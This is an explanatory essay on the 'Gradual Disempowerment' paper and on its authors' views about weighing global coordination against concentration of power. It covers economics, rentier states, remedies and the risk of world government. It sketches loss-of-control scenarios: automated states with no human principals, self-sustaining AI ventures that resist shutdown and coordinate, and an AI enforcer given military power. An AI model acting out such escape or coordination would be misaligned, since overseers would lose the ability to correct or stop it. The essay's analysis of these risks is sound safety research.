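# How the "Gradual Disempowerment" authors weigh global coordination against concentration of power

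## What gradual disempowerment means and how it differs from concentration of power

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces the people those systems depend on. Most accounts of catastrophic risk from AI describe either deliberate misuse, such as a new bioweapon, or a sudden grab for power by an AI system that has deceived its makers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that people could also lose control slowly, without any plot by AI systems or sudden jump in their abilities. Companies, governments and households would hand over one task after another because a machine does it better or more cheaply, until people could no longer steer the institutions they live under.

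Concentration of power, by contrast, means that a small group of people gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share. One example is a dictator with an automated army, who has lost no influence. The two dangers share some causes, and some measures against gradual disempowerment could lead to concentration of power.

### The paper and its authors

The six authors are Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. In July 2025 they published a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It makes the same core argument and describes the eventual loss of influence as "effectively irreversible".

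The Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague led the work, according to *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. ACS studies systems in which humans and AI act together. Its research draws on fields including machine learning, information theory and ecology, according to *Natural and artificial intelligence* by the university's Center for Theoretical Study. Kulveit, a physicist by training, co-founded the group and is its principal investigator, according to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. Ammann, whom the paper also lists under ACS, is a research affiliate of the group with a background in complex systems and political philosophy, according to Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*. The paper does not list Douglas under ACS, but Douglas has since written on a forum profile, "I'm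 a researcher at ACS". Duvenaud is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. The paper's argument reflects the group's interests in that it is far more about whole economies and governments than about how any single AI model works.

### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

The argument begins with societal alignment, the degree to which an economy, culture or state produces what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think today's systems are fairly well aligned in this sense. 80,000 Hours reads this as a claim about the net result, which allows for harms such as wars and pollution. It notes that over the long run the human population has grown, become richer and lived longer.

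The systems stay aligned with human interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy (explicit alignment), and partly because they need human work and cooperation (implicit alignment). A factory owner who needs workers, for example, has to pay them enough to live on and has reason to want them healthy and trained, whatever the owner thinks of them. Kulveit and colleagues believe people underrate implicit alignment because "we have never seen its absence".

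AI that can do people's work removes the need for human workers, which directly weakens implicit alignment. Explicit alignment weakens too, because much of its force comes from what people can withhold. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the boycotters have money to spend. Existing systems also reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. For example, a media company that profits from compulsive viewing could use AI to make its programmes much harder to turn off.

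Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at about 60% and consumer spending at about 70%. (The two overlap, since one counts income and the other counts spending.) Most income reaches people as pay, and most spending goes on things households want. Firms make food, housing and medicine because people with wages buy them. If wages disappeared, more of the economy's output could go to whatever companies, governments and AI systems order from one another, while people still chose freely what to buy from a shrinking part of it. These figures cover only the present economy and don't show that wages will collapse or who would receive the income instead.

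A similar problem arises in culture. Until now, a culture that left its members dead or unable to work tended to lose out to others. Once machines do the work, ideas hostile to human life could spread without making the societies that hold them poorer. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI-enabled coups who doubts much of the paper, singles out this argument for praise in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

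People go along with gradual disempowerment because the early steps benefit them. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours lays out, a financial firm beats its human competitors by using AI trading systems, and politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers. These people gain power, and their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy. *Position* says in its lay summary that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". The usual name for this is a multipolar trap, in which competitors each act sensibly for themselves but together produce a result none of them wants.

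In gradual disempowerment, each AI system may do what its operator intends, which researchers call single-single alignment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is not enough to prevent disempowerment. If AI systems obediently help each firm outcompete the others, they speed up the race between firms.

The three systems also affect one another. A government might protect human incomes by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A government that depends on taxes from those companies has less reason to refuse them. If it also has AI tools for influencing what people read and believe, citizens will find it harder to organise against the government or the companies. Because each loss of influence makes the next one harder to reverse, the authors don't expect any single healthy institution to rescue the rest.

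### What automation does to the state

The obvious ways to replace lost wages depend on the state. People could live on shares in AI companies, or on government payments funded by taxing those companies. Kulveit replied to Davidson that shares are worth something only while a state enforces property rights, and that taxation likewise needs a state willing to collect the money and pass it on. Either plan would make people more dependent on the state than before. Another participant in the exchange added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. It therefore matters a great deal what makes a state treat its people decently.

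Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and courts, but "Gradual Disempowerment" stresses an older reason, which is that rulers need people, first of all for money. A government funded by taxes on wages and ordinary businesses does better when its people are educated, healthy and willing to pay, and taxpayers can bargain over the terms.

Rulers also need soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. In February 1917 troops in Petrograd mutinied rather than go on firing at crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. Officials can check a ruler less openly, because a decree has no effect until clerks, inspectors and judges apply it, and they can stall, leak it or resign. These checks operate in dictatorships as well as democracies, though more harshly, and even a despot has to keep a fairly large number of people content.

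Some states have already partly escaped the first check. Political scientists call them rentier states. Their governments draw most of their revenue from a resource such as oil, so they depend little on taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a warning of what happens when a government can fund itself without its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison, arguing that a state that raises most of its money from AI capital would lose its incentive to look after citizens, much as oil states have. The paper's claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries. Those two illustrate how a government can afford to be generous while having little need to be accountable. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil,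 and its example suggests that this kind of revenue does not by itself undo good institutions.

The comparison also understates the danger in one respect. An oil state still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, and its rulers have to keep them loyal. AI could remove three checks on a government at once by ending its need for wage taxes, human soldiers and human officials. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would replace troops and police who might have refused orders. AI systems would draft rules, decide claims and answer complaints without clerks who might object. Governments would have ordinary reasons for each step, such as lower costs, faster service and the fear that a rival state will do it first.

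Voting could continue through all of this, but somebody has to carry out the result, and a government that ignored it would no longer risk citizens withholding taxes or soldiers refusing orders. Citizens would depend on the goodwill of the people or AI systems running the government.

### How far the loss could go

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of influence over the economy and the state shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basics such as food, shelter and physical safety, although the economy around them may be enormous. The first can lead to the second because people who live well only because the system happens to provide for them cannot make it continue when the land and energy they use become valuable for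 something else. The argument that lost influence could end in extinction depends on this step, which is more speculative than the steps before it.

People can therefore be comfortable and still have lost control, which makes disempowerment hard to recognise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation, defines disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to regain it. Parliaments and presidents might still keep their formal authority. A decade of harmful automation would not count as permanent disempowerment if voters could still reverse it.

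### An automated state with a ruler, and one without

Suppose a republic automates its tax office, army and ministries with AI systems that are all reliably obedient. In the exchange with Davidson, Kulveit asked whom such systems obey, and answered for two cases.

If the government's AI systems are loyal to the president, the president no longer needs anyone else's cooperation, and the republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Power is then concentrated, because nearly everyone has lost influence while one person, perhaps with a small circle, has more than any previous ruler. Kulveit expects both citizens and the existing state would fight such a change.

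Now suppose the AI systems are loyal to the state as an institution, to its procedures, its budget and its continued existence. No faction has seized power, and the arrangement may well look safe because it was designed to keep any one politician from taking over. Kulveit argues that the result is "a state with no human principals with any real power". The president signs what the systems prepare. Ministers could object, but they understand too little about how it all works to propose an alternative. This is full disempowerment, because even the people at the top have lost control.

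Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name. Centuries ago the monarch had a large say in customs and could spend the proceeds, but today only the name remains. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. That is a fair objection to using the example as a picture of gradual change, but the example still shows that a title can outlast the control that once went with it. The power that kings lost passed to other people, though, which would not happen in the automated state.

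Either outcome is separate from the process that leads to it. A coup concentrates power on purpose, but Davidson points out that drift can do so too. If owners and officials simply let markets and competition run, everyone else can lose their bargaining power, leaving a small elite in charge without having plotted to be. He calls the outcome similar to that of a power grab and the mechanism "very different". A gradual process therefore doesn't guarantee that all humans lose out equally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale of human influence from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence. The scale doesn't measure how that influence is spread among people, as the paper acknowledges, so a world under one all-powerful dictator might score well.

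For a citizen with no say, life in an automated state run by a dictator could feel much the same as life in one that nobody commands, but the remedies differ. Limits on who may command the AI systems give some protection against a dictator but do little about a state that nobody commands. Making the systems answer firmly to a human leader would solve that second problem but risk creating a dictator.

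Competition makes this hard to stop. A country that keeps people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply may fall behind countries that automate, so limits on AI would have to bind many countries at once. A body able to enforce those limits would need enough power to restrain every competitor, including the strongest. If that body also relied on automation for its revenue, troops and officials, the old checks on rulers would not constrain it either, and the people who set it up could lose control of it.

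## The paper's remedies and why limits on AI need international coordination

"Gradual Disempowerment" discusses remedies in Section 6 but acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. It sorts the options into four categories: measuring disempowerment, preventing excessive AI influence, strengthening human influence, and system-wide alignment, meaning keeping a whole society of people and AI systems working for people.

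Preventing excessive AI influence requires international coordination, because a country that limits its AI systems while others don't is likely to fall behind. One country, or even one research group, can make a useful start on the other three categories of remedies.

### Measuring disempowerment

People may get richer while losing influence, so governments can't rely on public complaints to detect the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics.

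"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring AI's share of GDP alongside labour's share. National accounts now split income mainly between workers' pay and owners' returns, so if a firm replaces its accountants with an AI system, the savings are counted as a return on capital, together with the return on its warehouses. A separate figure would show how much of the economy's output comes from AI. The paper also suggests tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Its cultural indicators include the proportion of widely consumed material that AI produces, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems have become. Its political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still follow the law, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

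These numbers are hard to interpret. Tax codes, for instance, were confusing long before AI, and AI could help ordinary people understand them. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects more generally that measures of AI adoption don't separate uses that give people power from uses that take it away. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may simply be getting more done. The post's author suggests interviewing the people involved and testing whether human overseers are rubber-stamping by sending them cases they ought to reject. A commenter replied that such tests miss institutional failures, as when an overseer spots a problem but the organisation does nothing for fear of legal liability.

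*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, looks for disempowerment in individual users. It counts deference to the AI as disempowering when it leaves the user with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. Deference alone doesn't count, since a patient who follows good medical advice has lost nothing. The study describes the loss that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind as more permanent and structural. That loss could happen even if every chatbot user in a country thought clearly, because the government could still stop needing them.

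The authors' project to measure that larger loss has not got far. Duvenaud told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, and others were "trying to make" a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud called this very hard, because they have to define what it means for a group to want something and then work out what would have happened had the group wanted something else. No finished index seems to have appeared by late 2026. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, covering the spread of AI through society, readiness for human-level AI by 2030, and threats to democracy in the United States.

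There are some partial substitutes. Frazier and Turan (May 2026) discussed Metaculus forecasts in *Scaling Laws* that point to a possible fall in overall US employment by 2035 and more pressure on entry-level workers. These forecasts differ strikingly from official projections. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and other areas. Job forecasts are directly relevant to people's bargaining power, but they can't show whether voters still control their government.

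In May 2025, Douglas listed the choice of indicators among the most useful open projects and admitted to making no effort on it. One difficulty is that governments would have to act on the results, and some may have their own reasons to reduce human influence. Another is that people learn to satisfy a measure without serving its purpose. If a regulator counts human signatures on AI decisions, for example, people will probably sign decisions they haven't properly reviewed.

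### Strengthening human influence

Elections and courts would have to become stronger than they are now to make up for the influence people lose when institutions stop needing their work. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want democratic processes that are faster and more representative. A parliament that takes two years to amend a law can do little about a market where AI systems change their behaviour every week.

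"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes AI delegates, systems that represent a person's interests in negotiations or decisions and can keep pace with other machines. Suppose a data centre earns an extra $300,000 a year by running noisy generators at night, which costs each of 10,000 neighbours the equivalent of $50. The noise does $500,000 of harm, so the neighbours could pay the operator $400,000 to stop and everyone would be better off. (If the neighbours have a legal right to quiet, the operator would have to pay them to continue, and stopping would be cheaper.) In practice nobody wants to organise 10,000 people, but their delegates could arrange the deal overnight.

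Economists call this Coasian bargaining, after Ronald Coase. Douglas thinks that frictionless bargaining would greatly weaken many, but not all, of the worst dangers from AI. But bargainers need something to offer, and people without wages may have little. The delegates would also have to be capable enough to make a difference. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AI systems capable of organising effective protest, and expects states to keep the strongest models for themselves.

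Better forecasting would help people act before they lose the power to do so. Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of the GPT language models, and others on a way to test forecasting methods. They train a language model only on text from before a date such as 1930, then check how much probability it gives to real headlines from 1940. Once a method works on the past, they can apply it to a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035. This is a good test for ordinary historical change, but it is less reassuring about a world in which machines do most of the work, since no period in the training data resembles that.

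Douglas also wants developers to build AI that works with people instead of replacing them. One step would be to create benchmarks that score a person and an AI system as a team, which would give companies something to compete on. Douglas concedes that such systems are harder to train, because developers have to teach the AI when to ask questions, and that tests with real users are expensive.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy, in which citizens vote on policies themselves, would help much. Douglas has since argued that giving individuals more power may not be enough, because people's wishes depend largely on the institutions and culture around them, and people sometimes vote against their own long-term interests. If AI systems shape what citizens read and believe, more frequent votes could carry that influence into policy. Duvenaud adds that governments don't ask voters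 about matters they consider vital. None of the countries that built nuclear weapons put the decision to voters first, though Duvenaud's claim that nobody ever held a referendum on building them is slightly wrong, since Swiss voters rejected a ban in 1962.

### Aligning whole systems

On system-wide alignment, Kulveit and colleagues ask how human values could survive in a society where huge numbers of people and AI systems interact. They hope to draw on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems, but here they offer a research programme rather than a policy.

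Douglas says the problem is confusing because citizens steer their institutions while the institutions also shape the citizens. A healthy democracy has a constitution, law enforcement, and people who want to keep them. Giving individuals more power addresses only their influence on institutions. Douglas would like a mathematical theory of influence in both directions, perhaps an extension of game theory to agents made up of other agents, such as a political party made up of factions, which are in turn made up of people. A good theory should explain, for example, why the US Constitution does not lead to the centralisation of power.

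Researchers can already simulate small societies of AI agents to see which arrangements last. Duvenaud welcomes this work but calls the models "ridiculously oversimplified". Douglas's best guess is that people will have to wait for trustworthy AI of roughly human ability to solve the theoretical problem. By then, much of the automation the theory is supposed to make safe may already have happened.

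### Limits on AI influence

The most direct remedy is to restrict what AI systems may do or own. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws requiring a person to approve critical decisions, such as a prison sentence or a military strike. Laws could also bar AI systems from holding assets or trading in some markets, so that people would legally own wealth even when machines create it. Governments could also tax AI revenue and use the money to support households and subsidise human work in important sectors.

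*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and urges governments to pass it early, while they still have reasons to look after their citizens. But even a well-timed tax could leave a government as independent of its citizens as a state funded by oil.

All these limits give up some of the value that AI could produce, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. Suppose a bank's AI system can assess a loan for ten cents, and the law requires a human review that costs $20. While the AI makes many mistakes, the review may pay for itself. Once the AI makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer, the bank gains only compliance from the review, and its cheapest option is to employ someone who approves every decision without checking it.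 Similarly, a human could get around a ban on ownership by AI by owning a company on paper and following the system's every recommendation. Firms can avoid a tax on AI revenue by booking the revenue abroad.

Duvenaud expects politicians to keep promising human oversight and failing to deliver it. He told Wiblin that he doesn't particularly fear one party taking and keeping power. He expects competition to constrain any party so tightly that it ends up disempowering the population anyway.

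### Why limits fail when one country adopts them alone

Strict enforcement could stop much of the evasion at home, but it would not stop other countries from refusing the limits. Those countries keep the value that the restrained country gives up and grow stronger relative to it.

An example with invented numbers, not a forecast, shows how quickly this could add up. Two countries start with equal economies. One limits AI and grows at 3% a year, while the other does not and grows at 8%. After 20 years, the first economy has grown to about 1.8 times its original size (1.03²⁰) and the second to about 4.7 times (1.08²⁰). The restrained country's share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to about 28% (1.8 divided by 6.5). Its citizens are much richer than they were and may be quite content. But if both countries spend the same fraction of output on their armed forces, the rival now outspends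 it by about 2.6 to 1.

The result depends heavily on the gap in growth, which nobody knows. If the rival grew at only 3.2%, the restrained country would still have 49% of combined output after 20 years. Rich countries have kept costly labour and environmental rules for decades without waiting for other countries, perhaps partly because the rules slowed growth only slightly. Limits on AI would be dangerous to adopt alone only if AI made a large difference to growth, as "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts it will.

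With a gap that large, even a broad coalition's share of world output would shrink. If countries with 80% of world output adopted the limits and grew at 3% a year while the rest grew at 8%, the coalition's share would fall to about 61% in 20 years. This calculation leaves out trade and sanctions, which a coalition could use to slow the others down, and any damage that unrestrained AI does to the countries that use it.

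Kulveit and colleagues call limits mostly stopgaps. As AI improves, limits sacrifice more value, and the first government to abandon them gains more. In May 2025, Douglas described red tape against gradual disempowerment as "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". Douglas thinks it can work only if someone finds barriers that are useful, feasible and clear enough to check. For example, countries would have to agree how to measure AI's share of the economy before they could enforce a cap on it.

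Douglas also warns against treating competition as the whole problem. A technology can make people self-destructive without helping anyone compete, as some drugs do, and an agreement to end the race between countries would not address that danger.

Limits on AI would last, even as a stopgap, only if the leading AI powers accepted common rules, a way to check compliance and a penalty for breaking them. The agreements of late 2026 fell far short of that. The White House accord of September was a voluntary deal between the US government and six companies, which promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but it would still bind no other country. The signers of November's Paris Call included Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands,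 along with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nichols (2026) in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has repeatedly made non-binding appeals for international governance of AI. The accord and the Paris Call both aim to make AI systems safe and secure, but neither restricts how much of an economy or a government those systems may run.

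## How the authors weigh strong global coordination against the danger of tyranny

Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination on AI, but their section on remedies does not discuss what people could do if the body enforcing it became oppressive. The abstract of *Position* calls more generally for "technical research and governance approaches" and mentions neither a treaty nor a world authority. Duvenaud and Douglas have since addressed the question separately. Duvenaud thinks a good future needs strong global coordination, but the prospect frightens him. Douglas doubts that a world government would solve the whole problem and wants an order that is neither too strong nor too weak.

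### Shifted burdens

Section 5.2 of "Gradual Disempowerment" contains the paper's closest argument to one about global coordination and tyranny. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when people use one system to correct another, more depends on the correcting system staying aligned. They call this a shifted burden, and it arises in three cases.

State payments can replace lost wages, but they leave people relying on the state's goodwill. If AI pushes culture in harmful directions, the state can control what circulates, but a government that can filter harmful culture can also filter criticism of itself. Citizens worried about the state can demand more democracy, but AI is helping to shape the culture their votes reflect. These fixes are circular because people rely on the state to support the economy and culture, and on culture to support the state. Each fix may still be worth having if people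 watch the system it makes them rely on more.

One can extend this reasoning to a global regulator, though the authors don't do so in the paper. If a world body capped the share of each economy that AI systems may run, governments would no longer have to out-automate one another, but every country's protection would depend on that body. People can sometimes flee abroad when their own government turns on them, and a badly run state may fall behind its rivals, but nobody could flee a global authority, which would also have no rivals.

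The danger of tyranny depends on how much the coordinating body controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has inspectors but no troops. It depends on its members for funding and can only report a violator to the UN Security Council, so hardly anyone fears that it will become a tyranny. Limits on AI influence would require far more intrusion. Nuclear material sits in a modest number of known facilities, whereas AI systems could be making decisions in every bank, ministry and court, and inspectors would have to look inside all of them to check whether human approval is genuine. A cap on the largest AI training runs would be easier to police, since those need huge data centres, but it wouldn't stop firms from replacing people with existing models.

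### Duvenaud's argument for a promise that binds everyone

Duvenaud arrives at global coordination by asking how people could keep anything in the very long run. In the August 2025 interview, which 80,000 Hours published in January 2026, he describes people living in luxury on a small part of a machine economy's output until that economy runs short of land or energy. A family's acre then starts to look "criminally decadent" because the same sunlight could run millions of virtual minds. Duvenaud doesn't find this far-fetched, since people already defend property taxes for pushing elderly owners out of houses bigger than they need.

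Wiblin objected that humans would surely have struck a deal by then, since Earth holds a negligible share of the solar system's resources and a machine civilisation could leave much of the planet to people while giving up very little. Duvenaud asked who would be on the other side of the deal. He compared humans to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. If the city has a single government that wants the monkeys to survive, it can protect the forest. If the city grows piecemeal, sooner or later somebody lives right next to the forest, has more children and wants the land. That neighbour values the land even though it is trivial to the city as a whole, and nobody can promise on the neighbour's behalf to leave it alone.

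Duvenaud concludes that "the only stable good outcomes involve some sort of strong global coordination". He also calls this "very scary", because getting it wrong could lock people into a bad outcome.

The comparison supports a rule that binds everyone able to take the land, including newcomers, for as long as the land is worth taking. It doesn't show that the rule has to come from a world government. A treaty has banned mining in Antarctica since 1998 without a global authority to enforce it, though so far nobody has stood to gain much by breaking it. Duvenaud describes a harder case, in which the reward for breaking the rule keeps growing.

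The monkeys also illustrate the risk of relying on a unified power, because they have no vote in the city and their forest lasts only as long as the rulers want monkeys.

Something less than a world government might be enough. Duvenaud helped organise a conference on whether any good social arrangements could last once AI matches people at everything. A political science student described there how competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare, much as an arms race takes money from the poor. Another participant responded with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance and still spend a lot on welfare. If that is right, a world of two blocs might avoid both a single ruler and a race to the bottom. But the model covers only two powers, and a third country with capable AI could upset the balance.

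### Coordinating while people still have influence

Duvenaud also sees a timing problem. People now have considerable influence over their institutions but are bad at coordinating. He expects their influence to shrink as AI improves, while the ability to coordinate grows. People can help write the terms of strong coordination if it comes early, but if it comes late, AIs may coordinate with one another after out-competing the people who would have wanted a say.

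Coordination should get easier because AI could help when neither side of a treaty can be sure the other will keep its word, which is an old problem. Wiblin described a possible solution he had discussed with the researcher Carl Shulman. The United States and China would each inspect an AI system until they were confident that it would carry out their agreement in all circumstances and had no secret loyalties. They would then give it enough military power to enforce the agreement on everyone, including themselves. Duvenaud strongly favoured developing this sort of technology, and he considers better coordination tools a big part of avoiding disaster.

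An AI enforcer like this would take on a great deal of responsibility that now rests with people. If the agreement were unjust or out of date, those living under it would have no soldiers or officials to win over. Nobody can yet inspect an AI system thoroughly enough to justify trusting it with that responsibility.

Duvenaud worries that coordination tools may serve AI systems better than people, who will find the tools harder to use. He expects continual attempts to create self-sustaining AI ventures, for instance by giving an AI system a bitcoin wallet and telling it to make money. Such systems would be harder to shut down if they could coordinate with each other. He isn't sure whether faster progress on coordination tools would help or hurt on balance, but would probably favour it.

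He has little confidence that people will act in time, because they can see a danger coming and still not agree to avoid it. His best example is the leaders of the AI companies, who became convinced that AI could threaten human survival and each decided to join the race in order to have influence. He told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI exist as separate companies because their founders failed to get along on exactly this topic.

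A disaster might not unite people. Duvenaud says that after COVID, half of people thought the public health authorities had done too little and half thought they had wildly overreacted. An AI accident could split the public in the same way. He is more hopeful about forecasting. A politician who wanted an agreement that required sacrifices could point to predictions from AI models that all sides already trusted. But he doesn't want anyone to take a step with very serious downsides on his word alone, especially one that attacks liberalism, which he considers fragile and precious.

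### How likely Duvenaud thinks a lasting tyranny is

Whether to fear a world government more than its absence depends partly on which of the two is stable, which Duvenaud calls "a big open empirical question". If the world is heading for a global government that will be hard to change, people should work on steering it, slowing it down or making room in it for different ways of life. If coordination keeps breaking down, they should work on slowing competition and protecting things that give no competitive advantage. His examples include family farms, children's laughter and particular languages.

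Duvenaud leans towards expecting breakdown. Rome grew more powerful, and then new religions and cultural rivalries formed inside it. The human immune system polices the body's own cells, yet some still turn cancerous. He says every past attempt to fix a set of values permanently has failed. Wiblin's intuition is the opposite. The number of independent political units has fallen as travel and communication have improved, and rival powers may agree to divide resources because they can foresee how destructive the alternative would be.

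The history of old empires is weaker evidence about an automated one than it seems, because old empires depended on soldiers and governors who could change sides and on rulers who died. An automated empire might have none of these weaknesses. Duvenaud accepts that future coordination will be much stronger than anything in the past.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100, but only a 5% or 10% chance of a stable hegemon, a single dominant power, that gets values mostly wrong. He therefore considers permanent tyranny much less likely than the other ways of losing what he values, above all runaway competition. He described his intuitions as very weak and said no one should take his answer very seriously.

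The lower figure covers all the futures Duvenaud considers possible, and in most of them competition wins and no hegemon appears. So even taken at face value, it doesn't mean that strong global coordination would be 90% safe. If he gave a lasting global power a hypothetical 20% chance of forming, a 5% to 10% chance of a bad one would mean that between a quarter and a half of such powers turn out badly. People deciding whether to build a global authority need to know that proportion, which he did not estimate.

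Duvenaud argues that people who hold a value want it to last, almost by definition. He would prefer to lock in broad values that leave room for a great deal of change in the details, and he fears a hegemon that locks in narrow ones. Wiblin points out that if there are objective moral truths, locking in today's views could preserve mistakes, just as locking in the science of the year 1000 would have done. Duvenaud agrees, but replies that people would still need to protect whatever they had got right, because competition rewards growth whether or not it is moral.

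### Douglas on nationalised labs and world government

In May 2025 Douglas considered a smaller step towards centralisation, in which a single nationalised lab develops advanced AI. Douglas guessed that this would probably reduce racing and therefore the risk of misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers never intended). It would also make misuse less likely. But it might raise the risk of a coup, and society would by default do less to build up its defences against AI. Citizens would also be more likely to lose power to the state, even without a coup. Douglas offered these guesses to illustrate how reducing one danger can worsen another, and asked other researchers to work out the interactions properly.

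A nationalised lab would end the race only inside one country. It could speed it up abroad, because a rival government might treat the lab as a weapons programme.

A world government could in principle also end the international race, but the dangers that don't come from competition would remain. Douglas notes that societies already contain patterns of behaviour that gain influence whether or not they serve anyone. For example, a ministry may widen its remit every year without any pressure from a foreign rival. A world government would not stop this, and would give such a ministry more to expand into.

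Douglas leaves the case for world government open, asking which parts of gradual disempowerment a heavily centralised world government would solve, what else would have to be true for the result to be desirable, and how hard it would be to set one up without a huge fight. The last question matters because the states with the most to lose would include the strongest military powers, and a war over who governs the world could do the damage the government was supposed to prevent.

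Douglas also asks what kinds of competition would continue inside such a government, and names coalition-building, sycophancy and vote-buying. Even without foreign rivals to worry about, officials would still compete with one another for promotion and the ruler's favor. AI could make flattery and vote-buying much easier, so the people who gained the most power might be those with the most persuasive AI systems.

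Douglas's hardest question may be how much local freedom a world government could allow without letting someone seize power at the top. If regions can develop AI as they like, one of them may build something capable of overthrowing the world government. To prevent this, the world government would have to watch every region closely, which would leave citizens with little protection from the government itself.

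### Bargaining and the "friendly Leviathan"

Douglas hopes that AI delegates could settle many conflicts by bargaining, without an authority to decide each one. For instance, if two countries' delegates could quickly agree on a price for slowing automation, the countries wouldn't need a world regulator to set the pace.

Bargains still need someone to enforce them. Douglas expects that, by default, property rights will not hold up well enough for people to keep their influence, and criticises existing models for taking those rights as given. If a client's rights are not secure, a stronger party could take whatever their delegate is negotiating over. Bargaining may therefore reduce the number of decisions an authority has to make, but some authority would still have to protect the rights people bargain with.

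Douglas calls the right kind of authority a "friendly Leviathan", one that is "neither too strong, nor absent". The phrase alludes to *Leviathan*, in which the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a powerful sovereign to save them from a war of all against all. Hobbes worried more about the sovereign being too weak than too strong, while Douglas worries about both.

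Douglas also argues that a civilisation and its people have to suit each other. Douglas recognises that requiring people to suit their civilisation may sound like totalitarian brainwashing, and answers that healthy democracies also depend on what their citizens want. That defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a dictator could make the same claim about loyal subjects. A better test is whether citizens who come to dislike the order can still change it.

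Douglas cites the US Constitution as an order that does not lead to the centralisation of power, but the example needs some qualification. Since 1913, federal spending has risen from about 2% of GDP to more than 20%, and presidents have gained a great deal of power. Still, none has become a dictator. James Madison argued that the branches of government would prevent this by holding one another back, since "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

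This works only while each branch can resist the others. Congress and the courts would lose that ability if the government ran on AI systems loyal to the president.

A global Leviathan built on Madison's principle would need several centres of power, each able to defy the rest. But a centre strong enough to resist an oppressive world authority could also ignore that authority's limits on AI. Douglas's phrase describes a balance between these dangers but not how to strike it. Douglas adds that working out the theory could itself be destabilising and might set off a scramble for power. If that has to happen, Douglas would like it to happen while people still have a decent amount of influence, which is close to Duvenaud's point about timing.

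### Delaying AI, and the other authors' views

The coauthors come closest to a shared position in their support for delay. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "lately we've all agreed" to say regularly that a coordinated delay in building much more powerful, superhuman systems would be good. By "we" he seems to mean the coauthors, though he didn't list them.

He himself only weakly supports the change. He expects that a real delay would move most private AI work into government programmes. He fears governments, and thinks it would be harder to recover if someone who didn't care about safety or the public good captured such a programme. He judges the change "barely on the margin" positive and not very feasible. He would back it in what he calls the Kickstarter spirit, after the website where pledges take effect only if enough people make them.

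Duvenaud and Douglas see much the same trade-off in putting AI development under government control, but Douglas does not say which side outweighs the other. They differ more over global coordination. Duvenaud thinks any lasting good outcome requires strong global coordination, whereas Douglas leaves open whether a world government would be desirable at all. Douglas also thinks people should at least consider that the best future might be one in which nobody ever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially everything people can.

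Krueger appears to go further. Duvenaud says Krueger wears T-shirts reading "Just don't build AGI" at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and hands out stickers. It is unclear from the slogan who would stop a government that built AGI anyway.

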